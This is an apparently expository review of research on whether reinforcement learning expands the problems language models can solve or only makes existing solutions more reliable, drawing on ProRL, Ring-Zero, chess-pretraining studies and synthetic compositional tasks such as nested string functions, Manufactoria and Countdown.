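Researchers can also stop a run too early. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a run that seemed to have plateaued. Restarting it for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. But accuracy can rise even if the model only becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve. In another experiment, the researchers looked at 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding (always picking the most likely token) before RL and right afterward. Before RL, the model could already solve all 29 when given up to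 64 sampled attempts at each.

### NVIDIA's recipe for long runs

The best-known long run is NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's report on the training, covers a model with 1.5 billion parameters that other researchers call ProRL-1.5B. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. It was therefore not a base model, and it may already have had behaviors that came from RL. The run mixed five kinds of task and took about 16,000 GPU hours, or three weeks on 32 GPUs.

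| Domain | Training problems | Gain in average score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 | 14.7 |
| Programming | 24,000 | 13.9 |
| Science and engineering | 25,000 | 25.1 |
| Logic puzzles | 37,000 | 54.8 |
| Following instructions | 10,000 | 18.1 |

Long GRPO runs often stall because entropy collapses and the rollouts in a group become too similar to compare usefully. NVIDIA's engineers tried to prevent this by sampling rollouts at temperature 1.2, after finding that runs at 0.6 became unstable. They also used DAPO's dynamic sampling, which replaces groups that give no learning signal because all their rollouts earn the same reward.

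The engineers also changed clipping so that a token's probability could rise by 40% before clipping took effect, but fall by only 20%. The higher upper limit matters mostly for rare tokens. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the usual 20% limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% can never reach it because its probability would have to exceed 100%. If the rare token's probability rose by the full amount in each of ten batches, it would reach about 6% under a 20% limit and 29% under a 40% limit.

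The engineers also added a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001, and periodically reset its reference model. With a fixed reference, a longer run can only get closer to the one policy that is best under the penalty. A reset makes the current policy the new reference, which changes the best policy. If each stage of training reached its best policy, it would multiply the odds of success by e^β. With β = 2 and a starting success rate of 1%, the rate would be 7% after the first stage and 80% after the third. Resets therefore let a long run keep changing the policy, but in this idealized calculation the relative probabilities of correct responses never change.

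The engineers trained the model in eight consecutive runs and changed the setup between them. When they extended the first run without changing the setup, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. Resetting the reference model and the optimizer restored progress. Later they penalized responses that failed to end properly, temporarily doubled the number of rollouts per question to 32, and finally doubled the length limit to about 16,000 tokens.

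Part of the large gain on logic puzzles comes from formatting, so it supports the objection less than it seems to. The starting model put its answers in a box, as mathematics benchmarks usually require, instead of between the tags that the puzzle checker looked for, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic. On harder categories, such as games and abstract pattern puzzles, the trained model often made no meaningful progress, which the engineers blamed on missing reasoning skills or background knowledge. The test puzzles also came from the same 96 task types as the training puzzles. All the scores in the table are averages over single attempts, so they cannot show what the starting model could have solved with more tries.

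### Problems gained and lost

Wu and colleagues gave the two ProRL models and their starting model up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and up to 2,048 at each problem in science, programming, logic, language and factual recall. Four of the eight researchers, Ximing Lu, Mingjie Liu, Yi Dong and Yejin Choi, had also contributed to NVIDIA's report, so hostility to the project probably doesn't explain the results. The table sorts problems by whether both models solved them (kept), only the trained model did (gained), only the starting model did (lost), or neither did.

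| Trained model | Attempts (mathematics / other) | Kept | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 8,192 / 2,048 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 8,192 / 2,048 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 8,192 / 2,048 | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 8,192 / 2,048 | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 4,096 / 1,024 | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
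| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 4,096 / 1,024 | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 256 / none | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every trained model lost more problems than it gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 48 and lost 175, a split that would almost never happen if gains and losses were equally likely. Version 2 gained 12 more problems than version 1 but also lost 12 more, so both versions had a net loss of 127 problems relative to their starting model.

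These counts understate how productive RL was, because the starting model failed only 841 of the 3,404 problems and solved the other 2,563. ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 5.7% of the problems that the starting model had failed, and it lost a slightly larger share, 6.8%, of the problems that the starting model had solved. Total coverage still fell from 75.3% to 71.6%.

Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, but the starting model had also failed far more problems there. ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 5.5% of the failed problems outside mathematics and 6.6% of those in mathematics, rates that do not by themselves support the prediction that RL helps most where the starting model is weak. SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, may lower the rate outside mathematics, since practice at reasoning is unlikely to teach a model new facts. Version 1, for which results on each benchmark are available, solved 7.5%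 of the failed problems outside mathematics when SimpleQA is left out, compared with 3.7% in mathematics. This comparison gives the prediction some support, though the mathematics figure rests on only five problems.

Some of the lost successes may have been grading errors. On SimpleQA, where another language model judged the answers, ProRL-1.5B-v1 lost 26 questions and gained 3. If a judge accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, a model that fails every time still has an 87% chance of being credited with at least one success in 2,048 attempts. Such errors would favor the starting model, because its answers vary more. On version 5 of LiveCodeBench, where unit tests check the answers, ProRL-1.5B-v1 lost 21 problems and gained 10. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in fourteen.

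NVIDIA's safeguards may have limited the number of problems the model lost the ability to solve. Wu and colleagues also trained the same starting model with ordinary DAPO for 300 steps and tested it on OlympiadBench with 256 attempts per problem. At step 30, it had gained 13 problems and lost 22. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61, and coverage had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%. ProRL-1.5B-v1, which was trained for much longer, gained 3 problems and lost 26 on the same benchmark. The two results are not strictly comparable because the ProRL test allowed more attempts per problem, which makes rare successes easier to find.

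### Puzzles with up to 16,384 attempts

Wu and colleagues ran a separate test on the Reasoning Gym puzzles, where NVIDIA had reported the largest gain, with budgets of up to 16,384 attempts. The table gives the percentage of questions that the starting model and ProRL-1.5B-v1 solved.

| Puzzle | One attempt, starting model | One attempt, ProRL | Largest budget | Largest budget, starting model | Largest budget, ProRL |
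|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring (hard) | 12.0 | 96.0 | 2,048 | 100 | 100 |
| Dice | 0.0 | 18.0 | 8,192 | 100 | 100 |
| Graph coloring (20 points) | 0.0 | 88.1 | 4,096 | 90.1 | 100 |
| arc_1d | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2,048 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| boxnet | 2.4 | 9.7 | 16,384 | 34.5 | 49.2 |
| Leg counting | 4.0 | 28.0 | 1,024 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Family relationships | 14.0 | 84.0 | 1,024 | 100 | 88.0 |
| Power function | 46.5 | 62.4 | 1,024 | 100 | 90.1 |

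The dice puzzles show how much the number of attempts matters. ProRL solved all of them within 32 attempts, while the starting model had solved only 48% after 1,024. A test that stopped at 1,024, as the largest tests by Yue and colleagues did, would have counted the ability to solve the rest as new. With 8,192 attempts the starting model solved them all, though some of its correct answers may be fractions it guessed by luck.

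ProRL kept its lead to the end of the test on three puzzles. In graph coloring with 20 nodes, the starting model was still catching up quickly, rising from 76.2% at 2,048 attempts to 90.1% at 4,096. On boxnet, doubling the attempts from 8,192 to 16,384 added 1.3 percentage points to the starting model's score and 1.7 to ProRL's. At that pace, the starting model would need tens of millions of attempts to reach ProRL's 49.2%. Boxnet answers are structured lists of data, but the researchers repaired common formatting errors before scoring, so formatting probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

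This makes boxnet the best evidence in the study that RL widened coverage at a realistic budget. The gain was easy to overlook because ProRL still solved fewer than 10% of boxnet questions on a single attempt. The same is true of arc_1d, in which the model transforms a row of digits. Hard graph coloring improved much more, but the improvement didn't make any new questions solvable.

On the last three puzzles in the table, by contrast, higher accuracy came with lower coverage. On the power function puzzles, ProRL reached 90.1% after eight attempts and stayed there through 1,024, so it apparently made the same kinds of error every time on the remaining questions. The starting model solved all of them within 32 attempts. The starting model's lead on family relationships is weaker evidence, since such questions presumably have few possible answers.

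More rollouts per question might improve training. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a science-reasoning model, calls this broadened RL and combines it with prolonged training. If a correct solution appears once in 1,000 responses, a group of 16 rollouts has a 1.6% chance of containing one, and a group of 512 has a 40% chance. Larger groups therefore leave fewer questions that GRPO cannot learn from.

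### A trillion-parameter run

RL might find more in a larger model. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RL directly to a trillion-parameter base model without showing it any worked solutions. Like NVIDIA's engineers, they used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001 and kept updating the reference model, in their case every 400 steps. They also raised the length limit in stages from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens.

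After 3,600 steps, the model's single-attempt accuracy was 89.1% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on AIME 2025. A smaller model from the same family, with 104 billion parameters, started out weaker and was still behind after 5,200 RL steps, at 71.7% and 63.5%.

Tang and colleagues also tracked pass@1024 early in training. It rose at first and then leveled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing. They conclude that RL has a discovery phase, in which the model starts solving new problems, followed by a sharpening phase, in which it solves them more reliably. Yao and colleagues proposed the opposite order, with exploitation first and exploration later.

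The early rise conflicts with the claim that RL never expands coverage at about a thousand attempts per problem, but it does not show that the model learned new ways of reasoning. Base models often give short or badly formatted answers, and this run rewarded the required format and encouraged longer responses. Either change could help the model use what it already knew to produce answers the checker accepts. The leveling off is ambiguous too, because a curve also flattens when few test problems remain unsolved.

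Tang and colleagues themselves describe the discovered abilities as dormant in the base model. They call pretrained knowledge a "rigid upper bound" and argue that RL cannot produce a proof technique that is missing from the pretraining data. Their experiments don't test this claim, because the researchers didn't remove a technique from that data and check whether RL could recover it. Some of the model's phrases do point to pretraining. While solving problems, it sometimes wrote that it might be having a "brain fart" or would "wing it". Nobody rewarded such phrases, and the researchers suspect that they come from internet forums.

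The type of starting model may explain why Ring-Zero's coverage rose while ProRL's fell. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint with RL applied after SFT on solutions to the same questions. Direct RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while RL after SFT mainly raised pass@1. The researchers suggest that the model had already been trained on the solutions during SFT, which left little to discover through RL. However, 32 attempts is a small number, and in many comparisons by Yue and colleagues the base model overtook the RL-trained model only with far more attempts.

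### How pretraining affects the return on RL

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to vary both pretraining and post-training in a controlled way. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then used SFT to teach the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and RL to train them on puzzles, rewarding a solution only if every move was correct.

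For four model sizes, the researchers ran RL from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining, 36 combinations in all. They described single-attempt accuracy R with the formula

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − 20),

where C is the computation spent on RL, measured in arithmetic operations, L is the model's prediction error at the end of pretraining, N is its number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The first term is the accuracy expected after 10²⁰ operations of RL, and it rises as L falls. The second term says that each tenfold increase in RL computation adds g points. The formula holds only before accuracy nears its ceiling.

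Models with lower prediction error after pretraining did better after RL, and the relationship grew tighter as RL continued, with the rank correlation rising in magnitude from 0.93 after 10¹⁶ operations to 0.99 after 10²⁰. Models with more pretraining also improved faster, since g grew with T, so RL widened the differences left by pretraining. For the smallest of the four sizes, the researchers could also estimate the accuracy that unlimited RL would reach. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47%, and pretraining error accounted for about 90% of the variation. The researchers found the same general pattern in a billion-parameter language model that they trained on mathematical text.

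A dependence on pretraining does not prove that RL only reweights existing behaviors, because a model that understands chess better may also be better at learning new strategies. The coverage results are more direct evidence. RL raised pass@1 at every size, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly for all but the smallest of the four models. Extra pretraining often raised pass@16 more than RL did with the same amount of computation.

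Shen and colleagues also examined how RL changed the probabilities of individual chess moves. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. The researchers tested whether raising all the pre-RL probabilities to the same power could reproduce these changes. RL sharpened the distribution on average, but the fit was only moderate because the effect varied greatly between positions.

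The researchers call the moves that RL made more likely "nearly absent" beforehand, which is only loosely true. A move with a probability of 4% turns up at least once in 16 samples about half the time. But a puzzle that needs three such moves would take about 15,600 attempts on average, so making each move more likely can make the full solution newly reachable with an ordinary number of samples. RL had less effect on how far ahead the models looked. They considered more alternatives at each point, but still struggled with continuations longer than five moves.

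If an ability is missing altogether after pretraining, adding it in post-training may take a great deal of compute. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning failed to teach models missing retrieval and reasoning skills unless it lasted about as long as pretraining. The researchers regard training of that length as continued pretraining. Their result concerns fine-tuning on text, so it does not rule out RL doing better, but RL has the added difficulty of needing occasional successes to reinforce.

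### Open problems in mathematics

In 2026 language models began solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve. OpenAI reported that an internal model had settled a long-open question of Paul Erdős in combinatorial geometry. The mathematician Noga Alon called the answer surprising and said the construction used sophisticated tools from algebraic number theory. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, the company's Astra model solved ten research problems in fields from group theory to cryptography, for about $2,000 in tokens in total. Earlier in the year, OpenAI (2026) had published attempts at First Proof, a set of problems posed by leading specialists, and expert feedback suggested that at least five of the proofs were probably correct.

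These results show that trained models can produce mathematics that no person had written down, so the models do more than repeat their pretraining text. The results don't show that RL did more than reweight, because a proof can be new to mathematicians and still be one the base model could have produced. The tools for the Erdős construction, for example, existed in the literature, so the model could have learned them in pretraining, and the achievement lay in applying them to this problem. The published solution doesn't show whether the model learned to make such connections during pretraining, mid-training, SFT or RL, or whether it found this one through a long search after training had ended.

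To find out whether RL widened coverage, OpenAI would have to give the same problems to copies of the model saved just before and just after RL, with the same tools and budget (about $200 per problem for the ten Astra problems). The base model would need its own test, because other training may have come between pretraining and RL. It would also need prompts that get it to attempt a full proof. A proof-checking program could verify every attempt. If only the copy from after RL succeeded, RL would have widened coverage at that budget. Researchers would still have to examine the failed attempts to learn whether the earlier copy lacked the key idea or had it and made mistakes elsewhere in the proof.

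## Learning combinations the starting model does not produce

Outsiders cannot tell which training stage taught OpenAI's models a method. Even when developers publish their training text, the text is too large for anyone to list every method in it. Synthetic tasks avoid much of this problem because the experimenter invents the basic operations, chooses which ones the model learns before RL, and leaves combinations of them out of that earlier training. If the model produces those combinations after RL, it cannot have copied them from earlier text.

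### Nested string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 small functions that change a string of characters, for example by reordering or filtering it. They gave each function a meaningless name, such as func_16, so that a model could not guess what it did. In the first stage of training, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definitions and had it write worked solutions for single functions. They kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the resulting examples, so it had to memorize what each function did.

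In the second stage, the researchers hid the function definitions and trained the model using GRPO, with a reward for the correct output string. A problem such as func_2(func_16(x)) is Level 2 because it nests two functions. The researchers split the functions into two sets, trained on combinations from one and tested on combinations from the other.

RL on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. Its accuracy on single functions peaked at about 90%, so applying one function after another should have solved about 81% of Level 2 problems, which combine two functions. The model solved fewer than 25%, and almost none at Level 3 or above. After RL on Level 2 problems, it solved 64% at Level 2, about 30% at Level 3 (up from 5%) and 15% at Level 4 (up from 1%), although it had never trained on more than two functions at a time. Each extra function still cut its accuracy by about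 half. If the model had kept the 80% reliability per function implied by its Level 2 score, it would have solved 51% at Level 3 and 41% at Level 4.

The comparison with SFT used rejection fine-tuning, which samples responses, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. On the same Level 2 problems, this method reached only 15% at Level 2 and never more than 2.6% at Level 3. Rejection fine-tuning needs correct responses to imitate, so the starting model must already have solved some Level 2 problems. It therefore produced some of the required combinations before RL, though rarely.

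*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports a similar difference between rejection fine-tuning and RL in an artificial grammar whose rules rewrite expressions. Rejection fine-tuning produced many rewrites that looked like shortcuts, and many of those were invalid. RL concentrated on valid combinations that the model could reuse. The researchers attribute the difference to this selectivity, not to the amount of exploration.

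The ability to combine also carried over to Countdown, a task in which a player must reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basic steps of Countdown, then used RL only on nested string functions. The model solved 35% of Level 3 Countdown problems without having trained on any combined Countdown problem. On the string task, it failed to notice or follow the nesting much less often, and 55% of its remaining errors came from getting a single function wrong.

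Yuan and colleagues use these results to reinterpret the crossing curves. RL only improved the model's ranking of responses on problems the starting model could already solve with enough attempts, but it substantially raised pass@k on hard combinations, where the starting model's pass@k was near zero. Averaging over both kinds of problem can hide the gain on hard combinations, and they call this the "reranking illusion".

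RL may have restored an existing skill rather than taught a new one. Llama's pretraining text presumably includes a great deal of code with nested function calls, so the model may have been able to handle nesting before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on single functions may then have made it treat every prompt as a single-function problem, and RL may have reversed this. The good transfer to Countdown fits both explanations equally well.

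The results do settle the narrower point that the training problems must require combination. *OMEGA* (2025) had reported the opposite of Yuan and colleagues' main finding. Its models, trained by RL on separate mathematical skills, often scored above 69% on each skill but in almost all cases failed problems that needed two skills together. Yuan and colleagues point out that this training, like their own run on single functions, never rewarded a combination. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that practice on separate skills did not reliably help with combined tasks, although practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills.

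### A puzzle the starting model never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for a task that the starting model never solved. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots, into a small programming language. Each robot carries a tape of colored symbols. A program can remove symbols from the front of the tape, add symbols to the end and route the robot according to the color at the front. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept only robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Because the language was new, no model had seen it in pretraining, but the prompt explained its rules.

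The starting model, an instruction-tuned Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO made no progress because it learns nothing from a group whose rollouts all fail. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and leveled off with almost no complete solutions. Partial credit may not have been enough because a program can pass some tests without looking for the sequence, for instance by rejecting every robot.

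Partial credit was still useful as preparation. When the researchers switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model failed more than 99% of the time for about 450 steps, then improved abruptly to nearly 100%, a pattern researchers call grokking. The model could still have had successes to learn from during the plateau, because each step drew 768 rollouts and a success rate of 0.5% would have supplied about four complete solutions per step.

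The starting model's 12,800 failures before training put its average success rate below about 0.02%, so the result is strong evidence that RL can widen coverage. It is weaker evidence that RL discovered an idea, because searching for a pattern while reading symbols one at a time is standard computer science that probably appeared in pretraining. The new part was doing it with this language's few commands. A further experiment, which replaced the warm-up with practice on other puzzle families, supports this reading. Practice on matching patterns led to near-complete success on the target puzzles, but similarly difficult practice on reading the colors as binary numbers did not.

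The recipe also has limits. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, partial credit rose modestly, but the model never produced a complete solution.

Sun and colleagues tested transfer with programs that simulate bouncing balls. After RL on six separate features, such as gravity or a moving box, the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of them, up from almost none. They suggest that code is easier to combine than mathematics because a programmer can merge two modules without inventing a new line of reasoning. The model still solved almost none of the problems that called for a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly.

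### Models with a known pretraining diet

Testing Qwen3 on an invented puzzle language does not show what else it learned in pretraining, so Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained their own models for *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. Each model had 100 million parameters and was pretrained on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems. In a short problem, Westhaven might have three high schools, as many elementary schools as high schools, and two medical schools, and the model would have to find the total. The same calculation could appear as a question about animals in zoos or a film festival.

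Pretraining covered problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Given 128 attempts per problem, the pretrained model could solve nearly all such problems, some problems with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. To exclude lucky answers, a program compared each response with the reference solution step by step. It accepted a response only if the final answer was correct and every required quantity appeared, was computed from the right earlier quantities, and had the right value.

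The researchers then ran GRPO on about 200,000 samples from each of four difficulty ranges:

| Operations in the RL problems | Relation to pretraining | Reward during RL |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 | Already covered | Leveled off |
| 9–12 | Partly beyond it | Rose significantly |
| 11–14 | Just beyond it | Rose significantly |
| 17–20 | Far beyond it | Leveled off |

On familiar problems, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, regardless of the length of the training problems. On longer problems, RL could raise pass@128 by up to 42%. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved coverage on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the model had not seen in pretraining or RL. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations failed because the model almost never sampled a correct solution to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL widens coverage when the training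 problems are at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

Greater reliability on each operation could produce much of this pattern. If RL raised the success rate per operation from 70% to 90%, the chance of solving an 18-operation problem within 128 attempts would rise from 19% to almost 100%. For a 10-operation problem, that chance would already be 97% before RL, so it could hardly grow. Checking every step rules out answers that are correct by luck, but it doesn't show whether RL made each operation more reliable or taught the model a new way to organize long solutions.

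Practice on problems with 7 to 10 operations brought no comparable gain on longer problems, which complicates the explanation because that practice should also make each operation more reliable. Perhaps longer problems also require the model to keep track of more quantities, a skill that short problems do little to train.

Combining the reward for the final answer with one for correct steps also raised single-attempt accuracy by 4–5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

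### How much of a new setting pretraining must contain

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether RL could transfer calculations learned in one setting to an unfamiliar one. They pretrained models on problems with 2 to 20 operations in one setting, plus varying amounts of two-operation problems from a second setting. They then ran RL on problems of all lengths, split equally between the two settings. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL did not transfer the longer calculations to it. When it made up 1%, RL succeeded even on 20-operation problems in that setting.

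The 1% figure is not a general threshold. In a 10-billion-token run, it is about 100 million tokens, which gives the model plenty of practice with two-operation problems. The kind of problem also matters. In another experiment, the second setting made up only 0.1% of pretraining but included problems of every length. RL then substantially improved performance in that setting, even when all the RL problems came from the first. When 1% of pretraining was instead devoted to two-operation problems, RL had to include some problems from the second setting. Raising that setting's share of the RL problems to about 10% increased pass@128 there by more than 76 points.

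Short correct solutions in the second setting mostly repeated structures from the first, while longer ones more often had different structures. RL had apparently done more than swap animals and schools in solutions the model could already produce.

### Dividing a budget between mid-training and RL

If RL needs occasional successes, mid-training can supply them by teaching the model from worked solutions near its limit. Zhang and colleagues compared different ways of dividing a fixed amount of computation between the two stages. Both used mostly problems with 11 to 14 operations, plus some easier ones to prevent forgetting. By their estimate, RL on one problem, with six rollouts of up to 2,048 tokens, costs as much as mid-training on

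5/3 × 6 × 2,048 = 20,480 tokens.

A billion tokens of mid-training therefore costs about the same as RL on 49,000 problems.

On problems with 11 to 14 operations, using 80% of the budget for mid-training and 20% for RL gave the best single-attempt accuracy. Using 80% for RL worked better on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage had included. On these hardest problems, combining the two stages beat RL alone by 10.8%.

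That advantage depended on the budget. At budgets of 8.4 billion token-equivalents or more, RL alone gave the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems, though the mixture with 80% RL still had the best single-attempt accuracy. Mid-training was an efficient way to prepare for RL, but RL could widen coverage without it when the pretrained model already had some successes on problems at the edge of its ability.

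### Joining memory to new information

Longer arithmetic mostly repeats the same few operations. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, instead studied combining two different skills: recalling memorized facts and reading new ones in the prompt. They invented biographies and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to memorize some of them. In one question, the model must give the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, but the model has to recall who the partner is.

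After SFT on the two skills separately, the model scored 35% on combined questions whose sequence of relations appeared in the combined training set, and 24% on questions with an unfamiliar relation. SFT directly on combined questions raised the first score to 90%, but the model scored only 18% on questions with an unfamiliar relation (an appendix gives 8% for what seems to be the same condition). Direct training had mostly taught the model particular sequences of relations.

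Cheng and colleagues then applied the same RL, on 12,800 combined questions, to several of these models. The model that had learned both separate skills nearly doubled its accuracy at all levels of unfamiliarity. Models that had learned only one skill did not generalize well after RL. Neither did models fine-tuned on a small number of combined questions, although they had started with about the same accuracy as the model with both skills. Initial accuracy on the combined task was therefore a poor predictor of how much RL would help.

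With up to 512 attempts per question, the RL-trained model with both skills stayed well ahead of its starting model. When the starting model had instead learned from combined questions, it caught up with the RL-trained model within 32 attempts. The researchers conclude that RL created an ability in the first case and only amplified one in the second. The first conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the starting model could already combine the skills on some questions. It solved a quarter to a third of combined questions on a single attempt. The persistent gap shows that RL extended this ability to questions the starting model kept failing.

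Before RL, 86% of first mistakes on questions the model got wrong involved information from the prompt, and the average mistake came less than a fifth of the way through the chain. After RL, 70% of first mistakes involved memory, and the average mistake came almost three-quarters of the way through. This suggests that RL made the model much better at connecting information from the prompt with information from memory, though it still sometimes failed to recall the last fact.

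### Solutions with an unfamiliar shape

A model that solves longer problems may only be repeating a procedure more times. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) separated this from the ability to arrange known steps in a new way. They used Countdown puzzles because every solution has an exact structure; for example, 9/3 + 1 has the pattern A/B + C. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers, and made all patterns about equally common.

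The models did learn to solve longer puzzles. With 32 attempts each, they solved 68–75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41–45% of those with six. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the pattern A/B + C from training, along with every four-number pattern built from it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use these patterns, first the short one and then its extensions.

Before RL, the models could already write expressions with the missing patterns, but they almost never wrote one for a puzzle that needed it, even with 512 times the training budget. RL taught them when to use an arrangement they could already produce. Counting expression patterns alone would not have shown this, because the patterns were not new.

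Some arrangements remained hard, such as division with the complex part on the right. For example, 6/(1 − 3/4) makes 24 from 1, 3, 4 and 6, but a model writing from left to right must commit to dividing 6 before it has worked out the divisor. When the smallest model used division, it was correct 61% of the time with the complex part on the right, 77% with it on the left, and 88% when the two sides were balanced. Models trained by SFT learned the patterns in a different order, so the difficulty does not come from the puzzles alone.

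Park and colleagues found a related pattern in Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that writes formal proofs. Proofs with the harder part last made up 35% of its SFT data but 29% of its output on the same theorems after RL. The researchers had no copy of the model from just before RL, so SFT may have caused some of this difference.

### When RL amplifies, combines or stalls

The experiments seem to disagree about whether knowing the separate skills is enough for a model to learn to combine them through RL. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Although the model had the separate skills, RL on chains of three to five problems helped only if SFT had included some chains of two. The researchers see this result as in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. A likely explanation is that Yuan and colleagues began RL with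 combinations of just two functions, which their model sometimes got right.

Qu proposes predicting such differences from two measurements taken before RL. Full-solution support is how often the starting model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how reliably the model performs each required step when given the intermediate result and told which operation to apply. Qu measures primitive coverage by the success rate on the weakest step, since one missing step can block the whole solution.

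Qu expects RL to amplify existing solutions when both measures are high. When only primitive coverage is high, RL may combine the steps, but it stalls if training never samples a complete solution.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each problem used two to four operations, with at least one F and one G. Qu prepared three small models in six ways, then trained all of them with the same RL, rewarding only fully correct solutions. The table shows pass@64 on held-out problems, in percent, before and after RL.

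| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 3.3 → 37.6 | 2.0 → 24.2 | 9.3 → 55.1 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50.0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18.0 → 48.2 | 63.3 → 99.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89.3 → 100 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |

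After learning F and G separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a held-out combination in 64 attempts. RL then failed to improve the two Qwen models because training produced no complete solution to reinforce.

Gemma improved even though its measured support on the held-out test was also zero. Qu found that, before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 RL training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. A model with that success rate would have about a 64% chance of showing no successes in the held-out test's 9,600 attempts. RL therefore had a few correct solutions to build on, but the test was too small to reliably detect such a low success rate.

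Full-solution support predicted the results better than primitive coverage did. Models that learned F and then saw 300 combinations still scored almost zero on G by itself, but they used G correctly in some complete solutions. RL improved these models. Models that had mastered both operations separately mostly stayed at zero after RL. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not show that primitive coverage improves predictions based on full-solution support.

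Models that already knew both operations did need fewer combined examples to start producing the combination. After 100 such examples, every one of these models had some successes, while every model that knew only F still had none. Abdulsalam and colleagues also found that exposure to the basic rules of their grammar was not enough, and that pretraining had to organize those rules into procedures that RL could later compress.

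The two measures explain the earlier results fairly well. Base models solve most familiar mathematics problems within a few hundred attempts, so RL mainly makes existing solutions more likely. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, Zhang and colleagues' model could already perform the individual steps and produced a few complete solutions, so RL could improve how it combined the steps. On Manufactoria, RL stalled until partial credit made complete solutions reachable. Partial credit is one alternative to training on worked solutions from a stronger model or a person, which directly teach the model to produce solutions it rarely or never produced.

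### Whether a combination is a new skill

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing abilities. By that definition, RL can teach new skills even if the base model already had all the component abilities. Requiring the components to be new as well would exclude almost all learning. A new sorting algorithm, for example, is still new even though it combines basic instructions that already existed. But an unfamiliar combination alone should not count as a new skill, because a base model routinely writes sentences that nobody has written before.

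Transfer is a better test, because a model that has learned only particular solutions should improve only on problems much like those in training. The model trained on nested string functions could combine functions it had not seen in RL, nest them more deeply than in training, and apply what it had learned to Countdown. These results suggest that the model has a general procedure for combining steps, which RL may have built or recovered from pretraining. The Countdown models likewise learned to recognize when an arrangement they had not been trained on was useful.

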